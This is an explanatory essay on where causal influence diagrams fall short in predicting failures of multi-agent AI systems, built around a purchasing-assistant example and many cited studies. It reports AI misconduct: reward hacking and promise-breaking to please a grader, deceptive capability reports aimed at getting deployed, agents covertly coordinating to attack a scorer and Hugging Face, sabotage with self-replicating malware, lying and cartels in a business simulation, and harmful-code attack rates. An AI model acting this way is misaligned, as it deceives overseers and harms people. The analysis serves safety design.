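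The authors replied that they had tried to show the key dynamics of each proposal, and that these two proposals were described at different levels of detail, which becomes obvious when one tries to draw them. They didn't claim that everyone should always use this kind of diagram. The reader had also tried drawing information flow and mostly found it more trouble than it was worth. The authors answered that information-flow drawings are surprisingly hard to make precise, whereas a causal influence diagram has an exact meaning.

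A diagram contains far less information than the system it describes. Once the eleven nodes of the purchasing assistant are in order, 55 yes-or-no answers specify the whole graph, while a language model acting as the researcher has billions of parameters. But a few of those answers can settle a question regardless of the parameters. If the checker sees only the report and the buyer's choice, and the report leaves out the user's price limit, even a perfect checker can't enforce the limit.

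The objection is much stronger against repairs that depend on a node working as its label suggests. Another reader doubted that counterfactual oracles, which earn reward as if nobody had read their answers, remove the incentive to manipulate. The proposal didn't explain why the automated scoring system would resist manipulation or measure the right quantity. The reader worried that such clever engineering produces safety measures that we merely don't see how to break. The authors agreed that their argument was valid only under those two assumptions about the scoring system.

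In the earlier example, the researcher forecasts whether shoes will sell out, and the operator hides some forecasts from shoppers and rewards only those. This removes the reason to cause a rush on the shoes, but something still has to read and score each hidden forecast. If a language model does this, a persuasive forecast might earn a point it doesn't deserve. The diagram correctly includes an edge from the forecast to the score, but it doesn't show whether accuracy or persuasion moves the score, because that depends on the function inside the node. The designer still has to test the scorer separately.

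### Agents that learn a different goal

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* assumes that a trained agent goes on acting "as if" it were optimising its training reward after training ends and the reward stops. The reader who doubted counterfactual oracles objected to this too, arguing that the objective that best explains a trained agent's behaviour would often differ from the one used in training. The authors called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

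The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation. In misspecification, the developer gives the system an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. A diagram can help with that, because the designer can draw the score and the real goal as separate nodes. In misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The reward was correct, so a correct diagram of it would have led a designer to predict, wrongly, that the agent would go to the coin.

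*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests whether such an agent is just confused by unfamiliar surroundings, using a simulated mouse that may learn to seek a corner instead of the cheese. The researchers scored the trained mice on reaching the corner, which they had never rewarded in training, and concluded that the mice that missed the cheese were still capable of pursuing the corner.

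Language models can make the same mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every question in a biased training set is option A. Rewarding correct answers therefore has the same effect as rewarding the first option, and the model learns to choose answers by position.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how the goal an agent learns depends on the whole course of its training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it reached first. The agents chose consistently enough that rankings of the objects fitted to some of the pairs predicted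 the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

So the agents had something like goals, but not simply the goal they were last trained on. Shape usually mattered more to them than colour. A feature that an agent learned to value in the first round of training still mattered to it after the second, even if the second object lacked that feature, and reversing the order of the rounds could change the result considerably. A diagram of the final round alone would miss these effects. Encouragingly, Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour from the training history with a simple model, though only in a deliberately artificial setting.

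The experiments by Højmark and colleagues partly suggest the opposite. They tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that implied opposite things about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

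| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

These versions had no safety training, and the size of the trend varied by task. Still, the late version behaved much more like an agent in a causal influence diagram, whose choices follow from its score. If this holds more widely, more reinforcement learning will make the incentive tests better predictors, but users will be worse off because models will act on harmful incentives more often.

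It would still be unwise to assume that an AI has one particular goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a causal graph to explain why an AI might seek reward, follow a mixture of habits or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term aim. Each of these motives can produce behaviour that scores well, so training could select any of them. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the graph leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, even though reflection might be the dominant cause of them.

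A utility node is best treated as a hypothesis about the agent's goal. If most of the good shoes in training came from one brand, the checker may have learned to approve that brand, and the designer can draw a second diagram with that goal. In this diagram, no directed path leads from approval through the user's satisfaction to the checker's goal, so the checker has no incentive to satisfy the user. A result that holds under both goals deserves more trust than one that holds only under the official goal.

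### Mistakes without a motive

Tests for incentives can't predict failures that don't benefit the agent, such as forgetting the shoe size, misreading a price or repeating the same search until its budget runs out. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* says that limited rationality and hostile inputs don't show up prominently in this kind of analysis.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

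error = bias² + variance.

Error consists of bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. Suppose the shoes cost $140. A researcher that always reports $95 has a squared error of 45² = 2,025, all of it bias. A researcher that reports $95 half the time and $185 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance because its reports are right on average. If low prices win approval, that incentive could explain the first researcher's error, but it doesn't explain the second's.

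Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, and found that the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This share was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same task, so task difficulty can't fully explain the rise. Variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer ones may differ. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

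That is a strong reason not to rely on incentive tests alone for a system of several agents working through long tasks. But incentives can affect which mistakes survive training. Suppose the researcher at first misreads prices upwards and downwards equally often. If low prices win approval, it loses points when it reads a price as too high and gains them when it reads one as too low. Training will then tend to correct only the upward misreadings, turning variance into a bias towards low prices.

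The graph can also show what a mistake would affect. The designer can add a chance node between T and R for the researcher's reading of the page, and follow the arrows from it to the report, the order and the user's satisfaction. No other agent sees the page, so nobody else is in a position to notice if the researcher misreads a price. The graph doesn't show how often that will happen.

### Different people draw different graphs

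Two careful people can draw the same system differently, and health researchers again have more experience with this. In *Reflection on modern methods*, one set of graphs came from the literature and another from experts in the field. The two sets shared several variables, but each also had some that the other lacked. The paper warns that experts can't always agree, in which case the result is several graphs instead of one.

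Such choices can matter a lot. *Let's DAG in* cites a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets and got very different results, some in opposite directions. One of the main reasons was that the teams included different variables. They were choosing statistical models rather than drawing diagrams, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* recommends drawing every plausible graph, checking whether they all lead to the same conclusion, and presenting each interpretation if they don't. *Building causal models in pain research* describes drawing independent graphs from three sources (published studies, a group of researchers and a group of people with chronic pain) before combining them. For the purchasing assistant, the three sources might be the engineers, a security tester and someone who has used the shop.

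The designer can check for closed routes in all the drafts at once by merging them into one graph that contains every edge from any of them. If the drafts agree on what each agent sees and the merged graph has no cycles, a route that is closed in the merged graph is closed in every draft, because extra edges can't close a route. The designer then has to settle only the disagreements that affect a result, and can use experiments to do so once there is something to run. Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm that builds a causal graph from the results of interventions and another that turns that graph into a diagram with decisions and utilities, which the designer can compare with the drafts.

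I think this limit is less serious than it looks. When two drafts differ, it is usually because the plan itself is unclear, and it is better to discover that before anybody builds the system.

### Systems that change their own wiring

A causal influence diagram has a fixed set of nodes and edges. Many agents can start other agents, give them tools and decide who reports to whom, so the graph of a run may not exist until the run is over. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* mentions a related difficulty with a system that modifies itself or breaks and gradually stops behaving like an agent.

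A diagram can represent ordinary feedback if the designer gives each time step its own nodes. It can also represent agents created during a run if the designer sets a maximum number. Suppose the researcher can start up to five helpers, each of which writes one note in each of three rounds and can read all the notes from the round before. The diagram then needs 15 decision nodes for the helpers, with 25 links from each round to the next. It can treat a helper that the researcher never starts as writing blank notes.

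The diagram is accurate, but it includes every link that might exist, so nearly every route is open and the tests rule out almost nothing. Hahm and colleagues keep the diagram small by having the agent revise it as it works, but this gives up the advantage of finding faults before the system runs.

A diagram is more useful when it shows what the system permits and the software enforces those limits. If the software lets helpers read only the web page and write only to the researcher, one node between T and R can represent all of them, however many there are. If an agent can grant new permissions while the system runs, no fixed graph will be reliable, which may be reason enough for the designer to remove that power.

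### Agents that misunderstand the game

Analysts usually justify expecting a Nash equilibrium by assuming that the agents know the game and reason correctly about one another. Agents that train together for long enough can reach an equilibrium without knowing anything about the game, because training adjusts their behavior to one another. There is much less reason to expect an equilibrium among off-the-shelf models, agents from different companies, or agents whose operators retrain them at different times.

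*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example with an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capability to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The system's payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the true capability and wants to deploy only an honest system. But the system believes that the human can't see its capability and that they want to avoid deploying a highly capable system.

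Given its beliefs, the system's best policy is to always report low capability. When its capability is actually high, the human sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. The system therefore gets an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it would have got 1 every time by being honest. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system believes it is playing, so a designer who computed the equilibria of both would miss it.

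*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) had already proposed a way to represent such cases. Each node in the network is a whole influence diagram, called a block. One block represents reality, and the others represent what an agent might believe about the game or about how another agent decides. An extra chance node, called a Mod node, gives the probability that one agent assigns to another agent using a particular block.

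In their baseball example, Alice decides whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob decides whether to call a pitch that makes stealing harder. Experts have advised Alice to steal. Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that she will follow the advice and a 30% chance that she will work out her best reply. His Mod node therefore assigns a probability of 0.7 to a block in which Alice always steals and 0.3 to the main block. Solving the network gives each agent two policies, the best one given its beliefs and the one it will actually follow. These can differ, so a network can also represent an agent that sometimes acts irrationally.

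The operator of a purchasing assistant might let the checker read the page after the researcher has finished training. The researcher would still write as if the checker had to trust the report. A designer could represent this by putting the edge T → K in the block for reality and leaving it out of the researcher's block.

Solving a network starts with converting it into an ordinary multi-agent diagram. Gal and Pfeffer give the maximum number of nodes in that diagram as the number in one block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. With one block for reality and one for each of the three agents' mistaken views, the purchasing assistant could need 11 × 4 × 3 = 132 nodes instead of 11. Gal and Pfeffer admit that even the converted baseball example is hard to understand. The designer also has to supply the agents' beliefs about one another, which are harder to guess than payoffs.

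The effort can be worthwhile when the other agents are not playing an equilibrium. In a rock-paper-scissors competition between programs, those that played the Nash equilibrium finished in the middle because they won about as often as they lost against every opponent. Gal and Pfeffer's program, which used a network to model its opponents, outperformed the top entrants.

Foxabbott and colleagues' own version lets agents disagree about the structure of the game and doesn't require their beliefs to come from a shared starting point. They say the older networks do require this, although Gal and Pfeffer say theirs don't. Nash equilibria still exist in the new version, but Foxabbott and colleagues think they are often unrealistic. They prefer to limit how many layers of beliefs about beliefs an agent has, find the best reply at the deepest layer, and work back up. A designer can do a simple version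 of this by hand, by giving one agent an outdated view of the system and working out its best reply under that view.

### Whether the components have goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal, because any such measurement only shows how well the system fits the model the observer has chosen. They mainly criticise the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which is based on how well a goal predicts behaviour.

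They argue that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Likewise, the researcher in the purchasing assistant might be pursuing approval, approval from this particular checker, or reports that sound favourable. If these always coincide in training, its behaviour there won't show which one it is pursuing. This is how the agent with the coin learned the wrong goal.

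Rajcic and Søgaard give a multi-agent example with two mice in a grid and cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. Each decision influences the other, so the causal graph contains a cycle, and we can no longer calculate the probabilities by multiplying one table per node. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that multi-agent influence diagrams can handle the example as a game, but only by assuming that the mice cooperate or compete in particular ways. If they compete, a mouse that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

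The cycle in the graph seems to come from how the example is described. Two mice that decide at the same moment can't see each other's decisions first. If they react to each other in turn, using separate nodes for each moment removes the cycle. Each mouse may still need to know the other's policy, as the researcher, the buyer and the checker do, and equilibria are hard to compute. But that difficulty doesn't mean the agents lack goals.

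Their point about interpretation is harder to answer. The researcher's score is written in the operator's training code, so it is a fact about the training regardless of one's view of goals. But using that score to predict what the trained researcher will do requires interpretation, and the evidence on goal misgeneralisation shows that the prediction can be wrong. An off-the-shelf model with a prompt may have no such score, and the objection applies to it in full.

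Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave together in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They acknowledge that a simulation is only relevant if it resembles the way people will later use the agents. They are also open to treating measures of goals as useful tools, provided that modellers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. A designer can use the diagram to choose what to simulate. For the purchasing assistant, a good first case would be an offer just above the user's price limit, where the researcher could win approval by reporting a lower price.

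## How predictions from diagrams compare with running systems

A designer can compare the faults found in a diagram with traces, which record what agents in running systems saw, said and did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The agents wrote programs, solved maths problems and did general tasks using web pages and files. They failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the framework and the benchmark.

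### Fourteen ways to fail

Six experts read about 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They started without a list of faults, noted whatever went wrong, and stopped when further traces revealed no new faults. They found 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work.

Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. In the final rounds they reached an agreement of κ = 0.88, where

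κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. Labelling all the traces by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model did it. On traces that the experts had also labelled, the model agreed with them 94% of the time, with a κ of 0.77. The κ is lower because most faults are absent from most traces, so guessing at the usual rates would already match the experts about 74% of the time. The model missed 23% of the faults that the experts had found, and 17% of the faults it reported were false alarms. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that language models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same run and definitions. Small differences between the shares in the next table therefore mean little.

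The last column of the table is a separate judgement, because Cemri and colleagues didn't ask which faults a designer could have foreseen. It is based on their definitions and on what tests on a diagram can detect, and another reader might well classify some entries differently. "Yes" means the likely cause is something a diagram includes, such as a link, a score or an agent's power to act, and "No" means the cause lies inside a single node.

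| Failure mode | Share of failures (%) | Could a diagram reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8 | sometimes, if the agent never sees the requirement |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5 | yes, the agent is able to take another agent's decision |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7 | no |
| Loses the conversation's history | 2.8 | yes, a link from earlier messages is missing |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4 | sometimes, if the agent never sees the stopping rule |
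| Restarts the conversation | 2.2 | no |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8 | sometimes, if the agent has no way to ask |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4 | no |
| Withholds information | 0.85 | yes, the agent has no reason to share it |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 | sometimes, if the input can't affect its score |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2 | no |
| Ends the task too early | 6.2 | yes, the agent can end it without anyone's consent |
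| Checks nothing, or only part of the work | 8.2 | yes, a checker or one of its links is missing |
| Checks the work wrongly | 9.1 | sometimes, if the checker can't see the facts |

The "yes" rows account for 20% of the failures, the "sometimes" rows for 42% and the "no" rows for 38%. A careful diagram might therefore have revealed 20% to 62% of them in advance. The lower figure is close to Chen and colleagues' estimate that about a quarter of workflow bugs are visible in the links. Even 20% may be too high, since an agent can withhold information by accident when it has every reason to share it.

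### The same wiring with a different model

In something close to an experiment on this question, Cemri and colleagues also ran two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, with each of two open models on 100 programming problems. The number of wiring faults should change with the framework, and the number of faults inside nodes should change with the model. The table shows how many of 100 runs had each fault.

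| Fault | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Repeats finished steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Ends the task too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Loses the conversation's history | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| Drifts away from the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |

With Qwen, the stronger model, the choice of framework made a very large difference to stopping. In ChatDev, pairs of agents talk until one of them writes a phrase that marks the end. MetaGPT works like an assembly line, which probably leaves its agents less to decide, but they often finished too early. A designer comparing the two diagrams could have seen that different agents decide when to stop, and under different conditions. Drift depended mostly on the model.

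Two rows of the earlier sorting now look wrong. In ChatDev, changing only the model raised the number of runs with lost history from 1 to 46, so this failure often comes from inside the node. Changing only the framework reduced the number of runs with repetition from 96 to 35, so the wiring must contribute to repetition. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) supports the second correction. It studies agents that work for different people and each keep a private record, and finds that repetition, lost history and restarts don't arise there because all three require a shared process.

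With CodeLlama, nearly every run in both frameworks repeated steps. Better wiring helped only with the more capable model. If that holds more widely, diagrams will become more useful as models improve, because a smaller share of failures will come from inside the nodes. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only two models, both far behind current ones.

A comparison using GPT-4o gives a similar result. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in design and coordination, but 1.56 times as many in checking. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev had fewer checking failures because it has separate phases for testing and review. A designer with both diagrams could have guessed the direction of that difference, but not its size.

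### Which failures ruin a run

Many runs succeed despite a fault. For example, Cemri and colleagues found poor checking in plenty of successful runs. They report that two other faults, not recognising when to stop and withholding information, appear almost exclusively in failed runs. But their percentages are consistent with about 30 runs of each framework, so this finding is based on two failed runs per framework for stopping and one for withholding.

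*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same 14 modes on an agent that carries out investigations, with newer models. Wrong checks separated failed runs from successful ones much more clearly in this study. They occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2. Repeated steps were common in both kinds of run (71% of failed and 59% of successful runs with Gemini-3-Flash), which suggests that repetition is often a normal part of investigating.

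A designer with limited time should therefore examine the checker's links first. In the purchasing assistant, the checker (K) receives the report (R) and the buyer's choice (B), but not the request (I) or the page (T). If the checker got a check wrong, the trace would record it as a model error, even though no model could have done the check properly with those inputs.

### What redesign achieved

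Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. In one of them, ChatDev, the agent acting as product chief had been ending discussions before the agent acting as chief executive agreed. One repair rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation and the checkers looked for unusual cases. The other changed the connections between agents so that work went round in a loop until the agent acting as technology chief confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until the loop reached a set number of rounds.

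The original system succeeded at 8 of 32 programming tasks, the version with new prompts at 11, and the version with new wiring at 13. The paper reports the gain from new wiring as 15.6 percentage points, which is five tasks. On HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with new prompts and to 91.5% with new wiring.

The other system was a pair of agents that solved maths problems in the AG2 framework. Its new structure had a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues tested each version six times on 200 exercises.

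| Version | Correct with GPT-4 (%) | Correct with GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| New prompt | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| New wiring | 85.50 | 88.83 |

With GPT-4, the small gain from new wiring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4), while the new prompt clearly helped. With GPT-4o, both repairs helped about equally. A causal influence diagram would show the new verifier and its power to end the conversation, but most of a new prompt's effect happens inside a node. Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how designers organise the agents rather than from individual agents' limits. Their results support this only in part, because 19 of the 32 ChatDev tasks still failed after the better repair.

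### Predicting failures before the first run

It is easier to explain a failure from the connections between agents after it has happened than to predict it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) aims to predict, from a system's specification alone, which of the 14 failure modes it is likely to show, and concludes that this "appears feasible" at the level of detail its experiment used. In the paper, agents estimate probabilities under different arrangements. In a pipeline, the later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. When agents criticised one another's answers, a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. In a third case, the agents settled on a midpoint, which doesn't fit any of the 14 modes neatly.

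A diagram can show whether the last agent in a pipeline has a link to the original evidence. The pressure to agree is harder to draw, because it may come from habits the model learned in training rather than from how it is scored. There are too few cases, and they depend too much on interpretation after the fact, to show how often such a prediction would be right.

A designer can test how well a diagram predicts a particular system's faults by writing down the predictions before the first run and counting the misses as well as the hits. If the designer predicts six faults and the running system shows eight, including four of the six, then two thirds of the predictions were right but half of the faults were missed. Both numbers matter, because a designer who predicts every conceivable fault will miss none but raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues' program did well on both, but it looked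 for known kinds of bug in finished workflow code, which is easier than predicting from a plan what agents will do.

A checklist of past failures won't cover every design either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists several modes with no counterpart among the 14. One is an undiscovered capability, where the agents never find out that another agent could have helped. Linking an agent to the others in the diagram assumes that the others know it exists.

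### The July 2026 incident

The most striking mismatch between a planned system and a running one so far is the incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

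The intended diagram would have had 1,200 separate pieces, one for each agent, leaving 719,400 pairs of agents with no path between them. Nobody can justify that many missing paths one at a time, but a single shared node that every agent can write to and read from connects every pair. The designer of such a system should list everything that more than one agent can both change and observe, including services that exist for some other purpose.

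An accurate diagram of one isolated agent would still have been useful. The agent's score came from an automated scorer, so an agent able to affect the scorer could have an instrumental control incentive on it. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, which OpenAI hadn't intended. It also concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Designers could therefore have predicted the incentive without the missing edge, but not the scale of the attack or the cooperation between agents.

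Even with the missing node added, a diagram with separate scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR reports that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to produce information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it expected something in return. A diagram that treats the group as one agent with a combined score would fit this behaviour better. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent much of their joint effort trying to get round that check. A diagram of the real scorer wouldn't have predicted this effort, but one of the scorer they imagined might have.

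METR's account also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. A small part of the communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

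Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety often doesn't carry over from single agents to groups. Some agents cited others' participation as a reason to continue an attack. It is unclear how much this influenced them, because an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to one another. If so, part of the cause was an earlier stage of training that a diagram of the test would have left out.

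Anderson also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. The missing edge went from one run to another. A diagram that shows a single run, or treats repeated runs as independent, would have no place for that edge.

Researchers had described failures of this kind in advance. Anderson points to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report which warned that agents working together might become able to do harm, or start to pursue harmful aims, even if none of them could or would do so alone. Such a warning can prompt a designer to look for shared services, but it is too general to identify which one to check.

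### Whether trained agents follow their incentives

Researchers can test an incentive prediction more directly by training agents, then changing a score or a link and observing the effect. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Farquhar and colleagues, and in both cases the results moved in the direction the diagram predicted.

Anderson reports two further cases from Anthropic that are relevant to competing agents. In one, Anthropic put several agents in charge of the same code and gave them slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. A diagram of this setup has a path from each agent's actions to its own success that runs through what the other agents achieve, so each agent could gain by stopping the others. The agents did try to stop one another, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The diagram shows the incentive to interfere,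 but it doesn't predict such extreme behavior over a choice of programming language.

In the other case, a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to some business training and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The competition offered the same rewards for cheating before and after, so the same diagram would fit both versions of the model.

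The Vending Bench result is a good reason to include an agent's training in the diagram, and to be careful with models that somebody else trained. A designer who buys a model for the purchasing assistant can see from the graph that the researcher would gain from a false report, but whether the researcher gives one depends on training that the designer didn't choose and may know little about.

### A language model that draws its own diagram

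Hahm and colleagues use diagrams differently. In their method, causal influence prompting, an agent draws its own diagram and consults it before acting. They tested it on RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 requests for a coding agent to run or write harmful code. They compared it with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that tells the agent to put safety first and look for risks.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary prompt (%) | Safety prompt (%) | Own diagram (%) |
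|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | refused | 17.8 | 30.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | attack succeeded | 69.9 | 54.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | refused | 10.9 | 26.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | attack succeeded | 73.1 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | refused | 22.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | attack succeeded | 64.4 | 42.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | refused | 11.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | attack succeeded | 73.4 | 59.9 | 52.1 |

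The diagram helped every model, Gemini the most, but at least a third of the attacks still succeeded in every case. All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Every case in RedCode-Exec is harmful, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect result. Hahm and colleagues therefore also tested agents on phone tasks, some of which were harmless. GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless tasks when they used diagrams, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. On a third benchmark, AgentHarm, which includes openly harmful requests, the diagrams were only slightly better than the existing safety prompt.

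These experiments don't test whether a designer can find the faults in a multi-agent system by drawing it. Each agent worked alone and drew the diagram itself while it was already doing the task. The results in the table also don't separate the effect of the diagram from that of making a model think longer about consequences. A wrong diagram might have helped nearly as much if it prompted the agent to consider what the code would do.

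### From diagram to limited release

A designer therefore has to test the diagram's predictions, preferably where mistakes do little harm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four stages: simplified simulations, an isolated sandbox with realistic conditions, a small real-world pilot with extra human oversight, and full release with monitoring. If a stage's results contradict the previous stage's, the team should find out why before moving on. The diagram belongs before the simulations, because it takes very little effort and helps the designer decide what to simulate.

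Simulations can miss problems similar to those a diagram misses. Reid and colleagues warn that short runs can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another, and that leaving out some tools can hide an agent's poor judgement about when to use them. Small changes to a prompt can alter how the whole group behaves, so the simulated agents should have the same prompts and tools as in the real system. Repeating the simulation with slightly reworded prompts is also useful for checking whether the result still holds.

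Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for these problems with a safety factor. If 2% of simulated orders break the user's price limit and the designer picks a factor of 3, the team should plan for 6% in real use. The factor depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real setting, and they offer no formula for choosing it.

If a fault occurs in one run out of 50, the chance of missing it in 30 ordinary runs is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, and it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reid and colleagues therefore prefer to provoke rare faults by changing the conditions, for example by withholding information from one agent, giving two agents contradictory goals or making a tool fail. The diagram shows which input to change for each fault.

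The same team returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. The report traces a path from a risk factor (a condition that makes a failure more likely) to the failure and then to its consequences. Prevention controls act before the failure, recovery controls limit the damage afterwards, and assurance activities check whether the controls work. For the purchasing assistant, free-text reports are a risk factor, an order that breaks the price limit is a failure, and unwanted shoes are the consequence.

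Their example of a prevention control is from travel booking. An employee asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, it leaves the departure airport and cabin class blank, so the booking agent stops and asks for them. The same fix could work for the purchasing assistant if every report had fields for the price and the user's limit. The edge from R to B looks the same in the diagram with or without the form, so the designer has to record the form in the description of R.

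The report also warns organisations not to assume that they control every agent in a system that deals with outsiders. The shop may have its own AI agent that rewrites the page to suit each reader. The page's text would then be a decision with its own score, and the diagram would need a fourth agent whose policy the operator can't inspect or retrain.

Evidence from real deployments may remain scarce for a while. Reid and colleagues talked with companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents, apart from coding tools that start helpers for parts of a task. Where companies did chain agents together, usually only one was active at a time, and it received the full original context. This arrangement avoids many of the faults described here, including the missing request.

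### The cheapest run for each fault

Most of the faults in the purchasing assistant need only one agent for a first test. Each test should change one input, keep everything else the same, and run enough times to tell a real difference from the model's ordinary variation.

| Fault | Cheapest run | Result that counts against the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer and the checker never see the request | give the researcher alone 50 requests with a price limit | every report states the limit correctly |
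| A stranger's text can steer a purchase | show the researcher alone a page with and without a harmless planted instruction | the report stays the same |
| The researcher has no reason to describe the shoes | show the trained researcher two different pages with the same request | the report changes to match the page |
| The researcher can gain from a false report | give the checker alone two handwritten reports that differ only in price | it approves both equally often |
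| The buyer can force the checker's hand | show the checker alone the same mediocre shoes with and without a deposit already paid | it approves both equally often |
| The researcher and the buyer can become lenient together | train the buyer beside a script that backs every offer | the buyer still refuses to back bad shoes |

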